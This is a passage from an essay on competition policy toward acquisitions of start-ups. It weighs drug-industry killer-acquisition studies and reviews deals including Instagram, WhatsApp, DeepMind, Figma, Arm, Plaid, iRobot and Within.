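A partial retest, *Are M&As Spurring or Stifling Innovation* (Malek, Seldeslachts and Veugelers, 2025), suggests the opposite. It followed 1,345 diabetes projects from 1997 to 2017, of which 144 changed owners. Purchased projects were about 24 percentage points more likely to end than similar projects that nobody bought. But the worst results came when the buyer had no diabetes research of its own, and so no diabetes drug to protect.

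Acquired projects did best when the buyer already sold a diabetes drug and had a project of its own with the same mechanism and similar patents. These acquired projects were less likely to end than those nobody bought, and the companies went on to file more patents. Malek and colleagues think the buyer and the start-up learned from each other.

This does not refute the 2021 study, because Cunningham and colleagues were mainly concerned with companies protecting drugs they already sold. Only two of the purchased diabetes projects had the same mechanism as one of the buyer's existing drugs. Also, only 13 purchased projects were in the group that did best, those that closely matched the buyer's own in both mechanism and patents. The diabetes study does show that projects often end after a sale for reasons unrelated to competition, so a simple count of abandoned projects, such as the 183 in the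 Commission's study, would greatly exaggerate the number of killer acquisitions.

Only 4% of the diabetes projects that Malek and colleagues followed succeeded. If the 46 projects that disappear each year in the American estimate would have succeeded at the same rate, patients lose about two new medicines a year. The true number could be higher, because a company has little reason to buy and stop a project that would fail anyway.

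*An empirical study of the impact of mergers and acquisitions* (Al-Chanati, Cattivelli and colleagues, 2025), by economists at the consultancy Cornerstone Research, found that purchased drug projects in the United States were more likely to reach the market than others. Small companies' projects also did better when a large company bought them than when another small one did. The buyer's money is a plausible reason, since an average final-stage trial cost about $255 million in 2013 dollars, ten times as much as a first-stage trial.

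Buyers also choose projects that look promising, so a higher launch rate does not prove that the purchase helped. It does not rule out killer acquisitions either, because the average launch rate can still rise if buyers help most projects and kill one in twenty. But Al-Chanati and colleagues are right to stress what may happen to a start-up that finds no buyer. They cite a 2024 paper in which Wabiszewski reports that about 55% of the biotech start-ups that received venture capital between 2005 and 2015 shut down.

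### Why most flagged deals would be harmless

Even a fairly accurate review produces many false alarms when harmful deals are rare. Suppose an authority reviews 1,000 deals and 60 of them are harmful, a share within the range that Cunningham and colleagues estimated. If the authority catches 80% of the harmful deals and clears 80% of the harmless ones, it will flag 48 harmful deals and 188 harmless ones. Both 80% figures are invented, because nobody has measured how well authorities judge purchases of start-ups.

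The review catches 48 of the 60 harmful deals. It also flags 188 of the 940 harmless ones, so only about 20% of the 236 deals it flags are harmful. If the authority blocked them all, it would block almost four harmless deals for every harmful one. Of the 764 deals the review clears, 12 are harmful, which is less than 2%.

A flag from such a review is a good reason to ask for documents but a poor reason to prohibit a deal. It raises the estimated chance of harm from 6% to 20%, still far below the "more likely than not" standard that the European Commission and the CMA have to meet. A second review with the same accuracy would bring it to about 50%, but only if its errors were unrelated to the first's. In practice, both reviews would probably rely on some of the same memos and experts.

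An authority can raise far fewer false alarms by choosing which deals to review. In the American drug data, about 227 of every 1,000 purchases involved overlapping projects, and in the model a company has no reason to stop a project that does not overlap with its own. If all 60 harmful deals are among those 227, the same review still catches 48 of them but flags only about 33 harmless ones, so roughly 59% of the flagged deals are harmful. The improvement comes from skipping hundreds of reviews that could only have produced false alarms, not from judging deals more accurately.

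According to Economists Incorporated, when the FTC reviewed Bristol-Myers Squibb's purchase of Celgene in 2019, it found that Celgene's Otezla was the dominant pill for moderate to severe psoriasis, that Bristol-Myers Squibb had the drug most likely to enter the market next, and that no other company had a comparable one in development. The FTC concluded that Otezla had to go to another owner, and its reasoning did not depend on proof that Bristol-Myers Squibb planned to stop either drug.

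### What drug researchers can see and AI researchers can't

Buccirossi and colleagues could not confirm a single killer acquisition from public sources, even though few industries are as easy to study in this way as medicines. Public registers list clinical trials, often with the reason one ended. Researchers can classify a drug by condition and mechanism years before it has customers, and patents link it to particular molecules and inventors. Researchers can also tell when a project has ended, if only because the announcements stop.

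AI companies do not have to register their research projects. If a cloud company bought the sixty-researcher start-up and dropped its training method, outsiders might never find out. AI research also has no equivalent of a drug's mechanism that an authority could use to define overlap. The method might compete with the buyer's own research, reduce the cost of its models or help it enter a market where it sells nothing. The start-up could also change its plans within months. Unless an authority can define overlap in a workable way, it cannot narrow 1,000 deals to 227.

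It is also harder to say what counts as stopping an AI project. A buyer might close a start-up's product but build the start-up's method into its own next model. This would look like a killer acquisition in a study like the drug ones, although customers might end up with a better model. Cunningham and colleagues warn that technology companies have weaker patent protection, depend more on valuable staff and leave less data to study. Few inventors joined the buyer in the drug deals, which largely ruled out hiring as a motive, but in an acqui-hire the staff are the reason for the deal.

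A purchase can also end the buyer's own unannounced project. A company that would have built a competing product may buy one instead, which some economists call a reverse killer acquisition. The start-up's product survives, so a researcher looking for abandoned projects would miss the loss, but customers have one product where they might have had two. To detect this, an authority would need to know what the buyer was planning to build before it found a product to buy.

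## Three deals that were allowed: Instagram, WhatsApp and DeepMind

Facebook bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, and Google bought the London AI lab DeepMind in 2014. None of these was a killer acquisition, because the buyers kept all three businesses going and spent heavily on them. Any harm would have come from removing companies that might have become independent rivals. Their success under new owners doesn't show whether the deals did this harm.

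### What the authorities expected of Instagram

In April 2012 Facebook agreed to pay $1 billion for Instagram, a photo-sharing app that was less than two years old and had no revenue. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), Instagram had just over a dozen employees and about 3.9 million monthly users in the United States. Facebook had about forty times as many users, but most of its service dated from the desktop era, while Instagram's founders had designed their app for phones.

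The Office of Fair Trading (OFT), the CMA's predecessor, closed its case on Facebook's purchase of Instagram on 14 August 2012, after only a preliminary review (OFT, *Facebook / Instagram Inc*, 2012). It reasoned that Facebook's own camera app was new and weak, and that Instagram faced stronger competition from other photo apps. The OFT then considered whether Instagram might one day compete with Facebook for advertising. Most companies it consulted doubted that advertisers would want a photo app on its own, and the OFT saw no realistic prospect of harm. It also thought Facebook would have little reason to cut Instagram off from other social networks.

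The FTC reviewed Facebook's purchase of Instagram for over four months and issued a second request for information. It then voted unanimously to take no action (ITPro, *Facebook-Instagram merger gets US FTC approval*). The FTC gave no reasons, so outsiders can't check its forecast. It told the companies in letters that closing the investigation was not a finding that the deal was lawful (King & Wood Mallesons, *Federal Trade Commission allows Facebook’s Instagram acquisition to go ahead*, 2012).

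The FTC probably had better evidence than the OFT. *Meta wins antitrust trial as judge denies that it’s a monopoly* (Silberling, 2025) quotes a February 2012 email in which Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that "what we're really buying is time". Zuckerberg told a congressional hearing in 2020 that the FTC had seen all such documents before it cleared the deal. The email shows that Facebook took the threat seriously, but it doesn't show that Instagram would have succeeded alone. The price is ambiguous too. Days before the sale in April, investors had valued Instagram at about $500 million, so Facebook paid roughly double. As in the drug example, Facebook could have paid the extra money to remove a threat, or because it expected to run Instagram better than its founders would.

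Two of the OFT's predictions later looked doubtful. In December 2012 Instagram stopped its photos from appearing inside Twitter posts. By 2021, Instagram was earning about $32 billion a year from advertising, more than a quarter of its owner's advertising revenue. This revenue doesn't conclusively refute the OFT's prediction, because Facebook's sales force and targeting technology sold those adverts, and the companies that doubted the appeal of a photo app had been asked about an independent one. But the OFT had treated Instagram's lack of an advertising business as a sign that it was not much of a threat, when the app was only eighteen months old and had not yet tried to build one.

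### WhatsApp's $19 billion price and tiny turnover

Facebook announced in February 2014 that it would pay about $19 billion for WhatsApp, a messaging app that charged many of its users $0.99 a year. WhatsApp's sales were too low for the European Commission to review the deal automatically. The Commission reviewed it only because Facebook asked it to take the case instead of leaving it to three EU countries to review separately, according to Bird & Bird's *Automatic linking of Facebook and WhatsApp accounts*.

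The European Commission (2014) cleared the deal in October without conditions. It accepted that messaging apps have network effects, meaning an app becomes more useful as more people join it. But most people used more than one, and the Commission expected consumers to keep a wide choice. It did not regard WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger as close competitors, partly because people joined WhatsApp with a phone number and Messenger with a Facebook profile.

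The Commission also considered whether WhatsApp could strengthen Facebook's social network. Even if Facebook combined the two, it would gain few new members, because so many WhatsApp users already had Facebook accounts, according to SCL's *Facebook Acquisition of WhatsApp Approved*. This argument doesn't address the possibility that WhatsApp would have built its own social network if Facebook hadn't bought it. The overlap in users might even have made that easier, since people could have moved to the new network with their friends.

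Facebook had told the Commission that it could not reliably match people's accounts on the two services automatically. In 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would start linking its users' phone numbers to Facebook accounts. The Commission found that automatic matching had been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. The European Commission (2017) fined the company €110 million, less than 1% of the purchase price, for incorrect or misleading information. Facebook said the errors were unintentional, and both it and the Commission said they had not affected the outcome. This is plausible, because the Commission had already considered what would happen if Facebook integrated the services. Still, an authority that relies on the buyer to describe what is technically possible may not discover an error until years after the deal.

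The FTC let Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp proceed less than a month after the company filed, although it had spent over four months reviewing the Instagram deal, which was about a twentieth of the price. One possible reason is that few Americans used WhatsApp. According to figures in the 2024 court opinion, it was on 9% of American smartphones and 99% of Spanish ones, which would give a European authority far more reason to worry than an American one.

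Europeans can still choose among Signal, Telegram and other messaging apps, as the Commission predicted. But in 2023 the Commission designated WhatsApp and Messenger as gatekeeper services, and EU law now requires Meta to let smaller messaging services connect to them. The need for this rule suggests that the Commission underestimated network effects in 2014. The purchase may not have caused the problem, though, because WhatsApp already reached nearly everyone with a smartphone in some countries before Facebook bought it.

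### The trial over both purchases

In December 2020 the FTC sued Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) to undo its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. It sued under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which forbids a company to gain or keep a monopoly by means other than competing well. The FTC had to prove that Meta had a monopoly and had maintained it by buying the two companies.

Judge James Boasberg decided before trial that the FTC had enough evidence to argue that Instagram and WhatsApp "reasonably constituted nascent threats" when Facebook bought them, according to MLex's *Meta acquisitions of Instagram, WhatsApp may demonstrate monopolization, US judge says* (2024). That decision let the case continue without settling whether the FTC was right. He heard more than six weeks of evidence in spring 2025 and ruled for Meta in November. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum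 Opinion* (2025) rests entirely on the FTC's failure to prove the first requirement, that Meta has a monopoly.

The FTC can ask a court for an injunction against a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. Boasberg read the present tense literally, so the FTC had to show that Meta had a monopoly in 2025. Proof that Meta had one in 2012, or even in 2020, when the FTC sued, would not be enough.

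The FTC argued that Facebook and Instagram competed in a market for sharing with friends and family, where their only rivals were Snapchat and a small network called MeWe. Meta argued that the market also included TikTok and YouTube. By 2025, only 17% of the time Americans spent on Facebook, and 7% on Instagram, went to content from friends. Most of the rest went to videos, largely short clips by strangers that an algorithm had picked, and people could watch almost identical clips on TikTok and YouTube. Competition from TikTok had also forced Meta to launch its own short-video feature, Reels, on Instagram in 2020 and to promote it even though it at first earned less than the older features.

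With both video apps included, Meta had about 30% of the time Americans spent in the market. Without YouTube, the FTC's own expert put Meta's share at 54%, still well below the 65% to 75% or more that American courts usually expect of a monopolist. Boasberg also said that Meta's share seemed to be falling, from 58% in 2022 to 54% in 2025. The evidence for that decline is weak because the two figures came from opposing experts, but his conclusion didn't depend on it.

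The judge did not decide whether either purchase harmed competition, or whether Facebook had a monopoly when it bought Instagram. He left WhatsApp out of the analysis because both sides agreed that it was not part of the market in dispute. He found it impossible to believe that users would prefer the Instagram of ten years earlier. He acknowledged that the app might still be worse than it would have been with more competition, but called direct proof of what would have happened "elusive".

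Under his reading of the law, the FTC would lose if a new rival arrived from abroad before the trial, even if it could prove that the purchase had harmed users for years before that. TikTok reached the United States in 2018, six years after Facebook bought Instagram, and the FTC's suit took almost five years to reach a verdict. The verdict for Meta therefore can't show that the authorities were right to allow the deals in 2012 and 2014.

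### The appeal

The FTC has appealed to the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals. It argues that the judge should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the FTC sued (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*). The American Antitrust Institute (2026) asked the appeal court to set aside the judgment and order a new market analysis. Twenty-eight states and the District of Columbia also backed the FTC (Texas and other states, *Brief for Texas, Alaska, Arkansas, Colorado, the District of Columbia*).

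In *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics in Support of Reversal* (2026), a group of economics professors objected to the way the judge defined the market. Economists usually start with a few products and ask whether a single owner of all of them could profitably raise prices a little. If too many customers would switch to something else, the market must be wider. The professors argue that this test fails when the company may already be charging a monopoly price.

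Economists call this mistake the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 Supreme Court case about the packaging maker du Pont. If a monopolist charges $3 for a roll of cellophane that would sell for $1 under competition, many customers will be close to switching to waxed paper, and a further increase would drive them away. An economist who runs the test at $3 will conclude that waxed paper competes with cellophane, even though hardly anyone would have considered switching at $1. Customers' willingness to switch shows only that the monopolist has already raised the price as far as is profitable.

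Meta's apps are free, so the closest thing to a price is the number of adverts. In one experiment, people who saw no adverts spent only 7% more time on Facebook. The judge took this as a sign that users barely mind adverts. The economists reply that one would also expect this result from a monopolist, which has little reason to cut adverts if doing so would barely increase use.

The economists are right that the 7% figure fits both explanations. Their objection weakens the judge's conclusion about 2025 less, because a company with a secure monopoly would not have needed to rebuild its apps around a rival's format. The objection matters much more for 2012, when TikTok did not exist. The economists also warn that a company could monopolise one market, expand into a neighbouring one, and delay a lawsuit until the two markets had merged.

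In its August response, Meta stressed how little of what users see comes from friends, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). The court had not yet scheduled oral argument when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Meta on 27 August. The FTC was still trying to revive the case on 6 October, MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reported.

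### Did Facebook remove its rivals or make them grow?

The FTC argued that Facebook bought companies it feared. Meta replied that its money, engineers and advertising business made Instagram and WhatsApp what they are. Both could be true. For example, if Instagram would have reached 500 million users alone but reached a billion with Facebook's help, Facebook would have both doubled Instagram's size and removed a competitor with 500 million users.

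WhatsApp needed little help to grow. It went from 17 million registered users in March 2011 to 320 million in April 2013, and was adding 800,000 a day well before Facebook bought it. It is much less certain whether WhatsApp would have challenged Facebook's main business. The FTC contended that Facebook feared WhatsApp would become a social network, but WhatsApp would have had to choose to do so, and its founders were known for disliking the advertising that pays for social networks.

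Instagram was more likely than WhatsApp to become a rival to Facebook, because people already used it to post pictures and follow others. It was also much smaller than WhatsApp when Facebook bought it, so more of its growth came afterwards. Facebook supplied computing infrastructure, spam protection and an existing system for selling adverts. But Kevin Systrom, one of Instagram's founders, testified at the trial that Zuckerberg later held back staff because he saw Instagram's growth as a threat to Facebook. If his account is accurate, users lost some of the benefit of Facebook's resources because one company owned both apps.

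Further evidence comes from companies that stayed independent, which developed two popular features that Meta later adopted. In 2013, Snapchat reportedly turned down a $3 billion offer from Facebook. That year it also introduced Stories, which let users post collections of photos and videos, and Facebook added its own version in 2017. Meta later introduced Reels in response to TikTok. When it withheld Reels from some Instagram users as an experiment, those who had it spent almost 50% more time on the app. An independent Instagram might have developed other popular features, although it might equally have spent those years copying Facebook.

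The 2012 decision to clear the Instagram deal was questionable, though nobody can establish what effect it had. Instagram was growing fast in the part of the market where Facebook was weakest, and people at Facebook discussed it as a threat in emails. That would have justified a serious attempt to weigh a small chance of a very large loss, but the OFT's published reasoning contains no such attempt. The case against clearing the WhatsApp deal is weaker, because it depends on a change of business that WhatsApp had not made.

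### DeepMind, bought before there was a market

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, DeepMind had several dozen researchers and no significant product. It was best known for a program that had taught itself to play Atari video games from the images on the screen. Google did not publish the price, but press reports put it between about $400 million and $650 million.

The European Commission never reviewed Google's purchase of DeepMind. In *Google's hidden empire*, Blankertz, Rock and Shaxson (2025) count more than 250 acquisitions by Google since 2004, of which the Commission reviewed four. They blame the small number of reviews partly on thresholds based on turnover, but they doubt that lower thresholds would help much unless authorities also changed how they analyse deals.

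The DeepMind deal supports that doubt. Nobody was selling general-purpose AI models in 2014, so an official would have found no customers to interview and no prices to compare. The official could have noticed that Google's own AI research group, Google Brain, was working on similar methods. But the two groups overlapped only in research, without a product, and universities and several other large companies were also active in the field. Almost any authority applying a "more likely than not" standard would have cleared the deal, so if allowing it was a mistake, an ordinary review would probably not have prevented it.

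DeepMind's founders worried about what a large company might do with the technology. As a condition of the sale, Google promised to set up an ethics and safety board and not to use DeepMind's work for military purposes. Google never named the board's members or published any decision by it, and journalists later reported that the board met once, in 2015, and then lapsed. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without agreeing to one.

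DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before they signed. After the sale, they depended on Google for money and computing power, and outsiders had no right to enforce a private promise. A competition authority can impose binding conditions when it clears a deal, but only if it has the power to review the deal and there is a competition problem for the conditions to solve. The founders were worried about safety, so even a full review might have done nothing to protect the board.

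In April 2023 Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain to form Google DeepMind, which released the first Gemini models that December. Blankertz and colleagues describe DeepMind as the company that went on to develop Gemini, which is true of the combined group. But Google researchers outside DeepMind had invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models. Nobody can say how good Gemini would have been if Google had relied on its own researchers.

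### Four ways DeepMind's story could have gone

DeepMind could have stayed independent and become a rival to Google. Its later success with Go and with predicting the shapes of proteins showed that its research was good enough, but money would have been the obstacle. DeepMind's British accounts show a loss of £477 million for 2019, and its parent group wrote off £1.1 billion of its debt that year. An independent DeepMind might have spent less and looked for customers sooner. But OpenAI started in 2015 with wealthy backers and still took $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019, which suggests that DeepMind, too, would have come to depend on a large technology company.

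Another large company might have bought DeepMind. Facebook reportedly held talks with it in 2013. If Facebook had bought it, there would have been as many independent labs as after Google's purchase, but Google would have had a stronger competitor. The harm from Google's purchase would then have come from who bought DeepMind, and blocking the deal might have helped competition even if DeepMind was bound to be sold. An authority that compared Google's purchase only with an independent DeepMind would have missed this possibility.

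DeepMind might also have run short of money and broken up. Google, Facebook and others were competing hard for the few people with the right training, and Google might have hired many of DeepMind's researchers one by one. In that case the purchase removed very little competition. It may even have been useful, by keeping together a team that could work on problems that take years.

The last possibility is that the purchase increased competition. OpenAI's founders, who included Elon Musk and Sam Altman, worried that Google would control advanced AI, in large part because it owned DeepMind. Otherwise, they might have started OpenAI later, with less money, or not at all. Former OpenAI staff went on to found Anthropic, so the purchase may have helped create two other labs. No merger authority could have forecast this in 2014. It would also have been odd to clear the deal on the grounds that people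 would fear the buyer's excessive power enough to compete with it.

These accounts differ on the direction of the effect as well as its size. More data from 2014 would not have resolved this difference, because the outcome depended on decisions that investors, rival buyers and the founders of other labs had not yet made.

### Why technology products disappear after a sale

Economists have also studied what happened to products in larger samples of far less visible purchases by large technology companies. *Mergers in the Digital Economy* (Gautier and Lamesch, 2021) examined 175 companies that Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft bought from 2015 to 2017. In about 60% of cases, the buyer discontinued the target's product under its original name. This was especially likely when the target was among the youngest companies.

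Yet Gautier and Lamesch identified only one deal that might have been a killer acquisition, Facebook's purchase of Masquerade, which made an app for adding effects to selfies. They looked for products that had competed with an important part of the buyer's business and that the buyer then shut down. Most of the discontinued products had not competed with the buyer in this way.

Affeldt and Kesler (2021), in *Big Tech Acquisitions*, used data from Google's app store to study more than 50 mobile apps that the same five companies had bought. The buyers discontinued about half of them. The surviving apps tended to become free but also requested more access to personal data. A study of prices alone would have counted those changes as a gain for users, although some users would probably rather have paid than given up more data.

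As with drug projects, a closure after a sale doesn't necessarily mean that the buyer wanted to stop a competitor. The buyer may have wanted the engineers or the technology, or the product may have been failing. To show that purchases cause closures, a researcher must compare the acquired products with similar ones that nobody bought. If 50% of acquired apps close, and 45% of comparable independent apps close over the same period, the purchases explain only about a tenth of the closures among acquired apps.

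Counting discontinued products can also miss harmful deals. Instagram, WhatsApp and DeepMind all survived and grew, so the count would leave them out. An authority that worries mainly about killer acquisitions could therefore clear the deals that matter most, because it reasonably expects the buyer to invest in the company it buys.

### Later purchases of whole labs

No competition authority appears to have published a ruling on the merits of any later purchase of a whole frontier lab. The nearest case is SpaceX's February 2026 purchase of xAI, which makes the Grok models. Elon Musk already controlled both companies, and SpaceX had no competing model, so the deal did not remove an independent rival. Even a detailed clearance would have shown little about how an authority would treat one frontier lab buying another.

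The lack of cases has several possible explanations. The leading labs have become so expensive that few companies could afford one, and a buyer with its own models would expect a long investigation. Labs can also raise money without selling themselves. Instead of buying labs, large technology companies have hired their staff, licensed their technology or bought minority stakes in them, and the authorities' published decisions on frontier AI companies concern such arrangements.

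## What happened after deals were stopped: Figma, Arm, Plaid and iRobot

When an acquisition falls through, outsiders can see what the target does on its own and check that part of the authority's forecast. This was never possible with Instagram or DeepMind, because those acquisitions went through.

### Adobe, Figma and the forecast of 2023

Figma makes browser-based software that teams use to design apps and websites together. Adobe sells Photoshop, for editing photos, and Illustrator, for drawing logos and other graphics. It also had a much smaller product, Adobe XD, that competed directly with Figma. In September 2022 Adobe agreed to buy Figma for $20 billion, about 50 times Figma's yearly revenue.

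The CMA's *Anticipated acquisition by Adobe Inc. of Figma, Inc* (2023) contains an unusually detailed forecast of how Adobe would have competed without the deal. In software for designing apps and websites, Figma had over 80% of the market by revenue and Adobe's XD had 5% to 10%. The CMA expected that Adobe would have kept competing through XD or through Project Spice, a browser-based product it had been developing for over two years. Adobe cut back its plans for Spice one week after it signed an exclusive letter of intent with Figma, and cancelled the project six days before it announced the purchase. Adobe said the cancellation had nothing to do with the deal, but the CMA provisionally concluded that the deal had caused it.

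The CMA also expected Figma to move into Adobe's main business, where Illustrator had a market share of over 70% and Photoshop over 80%. Figma's board papers had covered graphics and photo-editing tools since 2018, and its executives had considered buying companies that made them. Adobe's managers had studied the threat and were developing web versions of both programs partly in response. The CMA thought Figma could overcome the technical obstacles in the "near- to medium-term". It did not expect Figma to move into video editing or animation, where it rated Figma's ability and incentive as fairly weak.

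The European Commission took a similar preliminary view. It called the likely end of XD and any successor a "reverse killer acquisition", according to MarTech's *EU raises antitrust concerns about Adobe's purchase of Figma*. Adobe and Figma ended the deal in December 2023, saying they saw no clear path to approval in the EU or the UK. Neither authority reached a final decision.

### Which predictions about Figma came true

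In May 2025, seventeen months after the deal collapsed, Figma launched Figma Draw, a tool for making the kind of vector graphics people make in Adobe's Illustrator, along with products for building websites and marketing material (Slashdot's *Figma's Big AI Update Takes On Adobe, WordPress, and Canva* (2025)). It has done less in photo editing, mainly adding AI tools for creating and altering images. These launches support the CMA's forecast, but they don't show that Illustrator or Photoshop lost many customers, and Adobe doesn't publish separate sales figures for the two programs.

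The CMA was less successful with animation. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, Figma (2026) listed a new feature, Motion, and tools for generating video with AI. The CMA had mentioned AI mainly as a possible longer-term threat to Adobe, and thought any competitive pressure from it was weak at most. Two and a half years later, AI had made it much easier for a design company to add features outside its speciality. An authority could have missed this even after reading all of Figma's board papers from 2022.

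The prediction about Adobe has been the least accurate. In January 2024 Adobe said it had no plans to invest further in XD, and Bloomberg's *Adobe Gives Up on Web-Design Product to Rival Figma After Deal Collapse* (2024) reported that the company was ending its effort to compete with Figma in this field. Adobe's general counsel had said in 2022 that XD earned only about $17 million a year on its own and had 19 developers. Adobe still maintains XD, and released a security fix in August 2026, but the program no longer puts much competitive pressure on rivals.

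Adobe might have stayed in the market if it had never tried to buy Figma. By January 2024 it had done no work on Spice for sixteen months, while Figma had kept improving its product. If the CMA was right about why Adobe cancelled Spice, the attempted purchase had already removed a competitor, and stopping the deal came too late to bring it back. Still, Adobe had billions of dollars to spend after the deal collapsed and chose not to restart Spice, so the CMA probably overestimated how much Adobe wanted to compete in this market.

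### Figma's share price

Figma went public in July 2025 at $33 a share, which valued it at $19.3 billion, slightly less than Adobe had offered. The shares closed their first day at $115.50, and Renaissance Capital, which tracks new listings, put the company's value at nearly $70 billion. Jonathan Kanter, who had led antitrust enforcement at the Department of Justice while it investigated the deal, told Figma's investors, "You're welcome" (Semafor's *‘You’re welcome’* (2025)). Lina Khan, who had chaired the FTC, also treated the listing as a vindication. The investor Vinod Khosla accused her of claiming to have foreseen something obvious only in hindsight.

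By 5 November 2026 the shares had fallen to $18.73, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Figma Drops 10% After Filing Q3 2026 Results With the SEC* (2026). With about 527 million shares, Figma was worth roughly $9.9 billion, half of Adobe's offer. Anyone who took the first-day price as proof that the authorities were right would have to take this price as proof that they were wrong. Yet Figma's third-quarter revenue was up 43% on a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Figma Expands AI Credits at Current Prices as Shares Fall 7%* (2026) reported that investors had worried that AI models might threaten the business.

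Merger law is concerned with what customers pay and what they get. Figma Draw is better evidence of that than either share price, because share prices reflect what investors expect to earn. Adobe's offer might have been a very good deal for Figma's shareholders because it would have ended competition between the two companies.

### Nvidia and Arm

Arm, a British company, designs processors and licenses the designs to other companies for use in phones, cars and data centres. In September 2020 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Arm from the Japanese investment group SoftBank for $40 billion. Nvidia would have owned designs that many of its competitors needed.

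The CMA found that if Nvidia bought Arm, it could restrict competitors' access to Arm's designs or make their products work less well with Nvidia's, and would have reason to do so. The CMA was worried about chips for data centres, cars, games consoles and internet-connected devices. The FTC (2021) sued to block the purchase that December, arguing that Nvidia would also have the means and incentive to stifle new technologies. Nvidia and SoftBank abandoned the deal in February 2022.

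These forecasts described how Nvidia would behave as Arm's owner, which it never became, so later events can't directly confirm or refute them. Nvidia and Arm's own forecast is easier to check. They told the CMA that an independent Arm would struggle to fund the work needed to challenge Intel's designs in data centres. Instead, Arm listed on the stock market in 2023, and its revenue grew from $2.7 billion in the year to March 2022 to $4.0 billion in the year to March 2025. Microsoft and Google joined Amazon in designing their own data-centre processors based on Arm technology. The boom in AI spending, which no one forecasting in 2021 could have counted on, helped Arm a great deal.

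Nvidia also got much of what it wanted without buying Arm. It kept a long-term licence and built its Grace data-centre processors on Arm's designs. This counts in favour of stopping the deal, because it suggests that Nvidia didn't need to own Arm to make better products.

Arm has since become less neutral. In March 2026 it announced its own data-centre processor, with Meta as the first major customer, so it now competes with some of the companies that license its designs. It had already fought a long court case with one of them, Qualcomm, over the terms of its licences. Part of the conflict of interest that authorities feared under Nvidia has therefore appeared anyway. The danger would probably have been greater under Nvidia, which already sold most of the specialised chips used to train AI models. But the authorities were comparing Nvidia's ownership with a neutral Arm, and Arm stayed neutral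 for only about four years after the deal collapsed.

### Visa and Plaid

Plaid makes software that connects apps to people's bank accounts, so that a budgeting app, for example, can read a customer's transactions. Visa agreed to buy it for $5.3 billion in January 2020. The Department of Justice sued to block the deal in November, and the companies dropped it two months later.

The department argued that Plaid was planning a service that would let shoppers pay online sellers straight from their bank accounts, without a debit card. Plaid already had connections to banks and millions of consumers, which a new payment company would have needed years to build. Visa handled about 70% of online debit payments in the United States, and its chief executive had called the purchase an "insurance policy" against a threat to that business. Visa's staff estimated that Plaid could cost it $300 million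 to $500 million by 2024.

Plaid did go into payments, and now sells tools that let companies take money directly from customers' bank accounts, mostly over payment systems that the banks already run. But it has not become a major alternative to debit cards in shops or online. When the Department of Justice sued Visa in September 2024 for monopolising debit payments, it alleged that Visa still handled more than 60% of American debit transactions and collected over $7 billion a year in fees on them. The loss Visa had feared from Plaid was about 4% to 7% of those fees, so Plaid could have caused that loss without making much difference to the average shopper.

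Plaid has also depended on the banks whose cards it hoped to replace. In 2025 it agreed to pay JPMorgan Chase for access to customers' account data. Direct payments are cheap for sellers, but many shoppers have little reason to give up a card that already works and may protect them better.

Plaid did enter the market, as the department predicted, but so far its entry has mattered less than the department expected. The case for stopping the deal was still reasonable. Visa had written down its fears before the deal, and even a small chance of real competition to such a large monopoly could have been worth protecting.

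Plaid's valuation rose to $13.4 billion within months of the deal's collapse and fell to $6.1 billion in 2025. As with Figma, anyone who judged the case by the company's valuation could have reached opposite conclusions in different years.

### Amazon and iRobot

Amazon agreed in August 2022 to buy iRobot, the American maker of Roomba robot vacuum cleaners, for about $1.7 billion. The European Commission worried that Amazon might then restrict competing makers' access to customers, which is known as foreclosure. Many Europeans buy robot vacuums on Amazon, and the company could have removed competing models from its store, shown them lower in search results or charged their makers more for advertising. The CMA cleared the deal in June 2023, finding that iRobot had only a modest position in the UK and faced several strong competitors.

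The companies abandoned the deal in January 2024. iRobot announced the same day that it would cut about 31% of its staff. Its sales had fallen from nearly $1.6 billion in 2021 to about $890 million in 2023, and they fell to about $680 million in 2024 as Chinese companies such as Roborock took more of the market. American tariffs added to its costs in 2025. iRobot filed for bankruptcy that December, and its Chinese contract manufacturer, Picea, took it over.

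The European Commission objected to the deal mainly because it feared what Amazon would do to other makers of robot vacuums. Critics often cite the bankruptcy as proof that the Commission made a mistake, but that concern did not depend on iRobot thriving alone. Amazon's money might have saved iRobot, but we can't tell from the bankruptcy whether that would have given the other makers a stronger competitor or come at their expense.

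A better criticism is that the Commission had another way to deal with the danger. From March 2024, the EU's rules for gatekeepers banned Amazon from favouring its own products in its store's rankings. Enforcing that rule is harder than blocking a merger, and the Commission could not have been sure in 2023 that it would work. But the rule made the worst outcome of clearing the deal less likely, and the risk that iRobot would fail alone was already visible, since the company had taken out a $200 million loan in July 2023 to keep operating during the review.

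The review itself may have done some of the damage. iRobot's sales fell and its debt grew during the seventeen months it waited for Amazon to complete the purchase. On this evidence, stopping the deal probably did more harm than good, though that depends on how well the gatekeeper rules would have restrained Amazon.

### Meta and Within, where the court let the deal through

In 2021 Meta agreed to buy Within, which made the virtual-reality fitness app Supernatural, reportedly for about $400 million. Meta made virtual-reality headsets but had no dedicated fitness app. The FTC sued in July 2022, arguing that Meta would otherwise have built its own app and competed with Within.

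American courts recognise two versions of this argument. The first, called actual potential competition, is that the buyer would probably have entered the market and made it more competitive. The second, called perceived potential competition, is that companies already in the market behave better because they fear that the buyer will enter, even if it has no real plan to do so.

Judge Edward Davila ruled for Meta in January 2023. He accepted that virtual-reality fitness apps formed a separate market and that a few companies dominated it. For actual potential competition, he required a "reasonable probability" that Meta would have entered on its own, which he took to mean noticeably more than 50%. Meta clearly had the money and the engineers, but it had no experience producing workouts and no instructors or studio to film them. Some staff had suggested working with the exercise company Peloton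 to turn Meta's rhythm game, Beat Saber, into a fitness app, but the idea had not become a firm plan. The judge also found too little evidence that fear of Meta had changed how Within or its competitors behaved.

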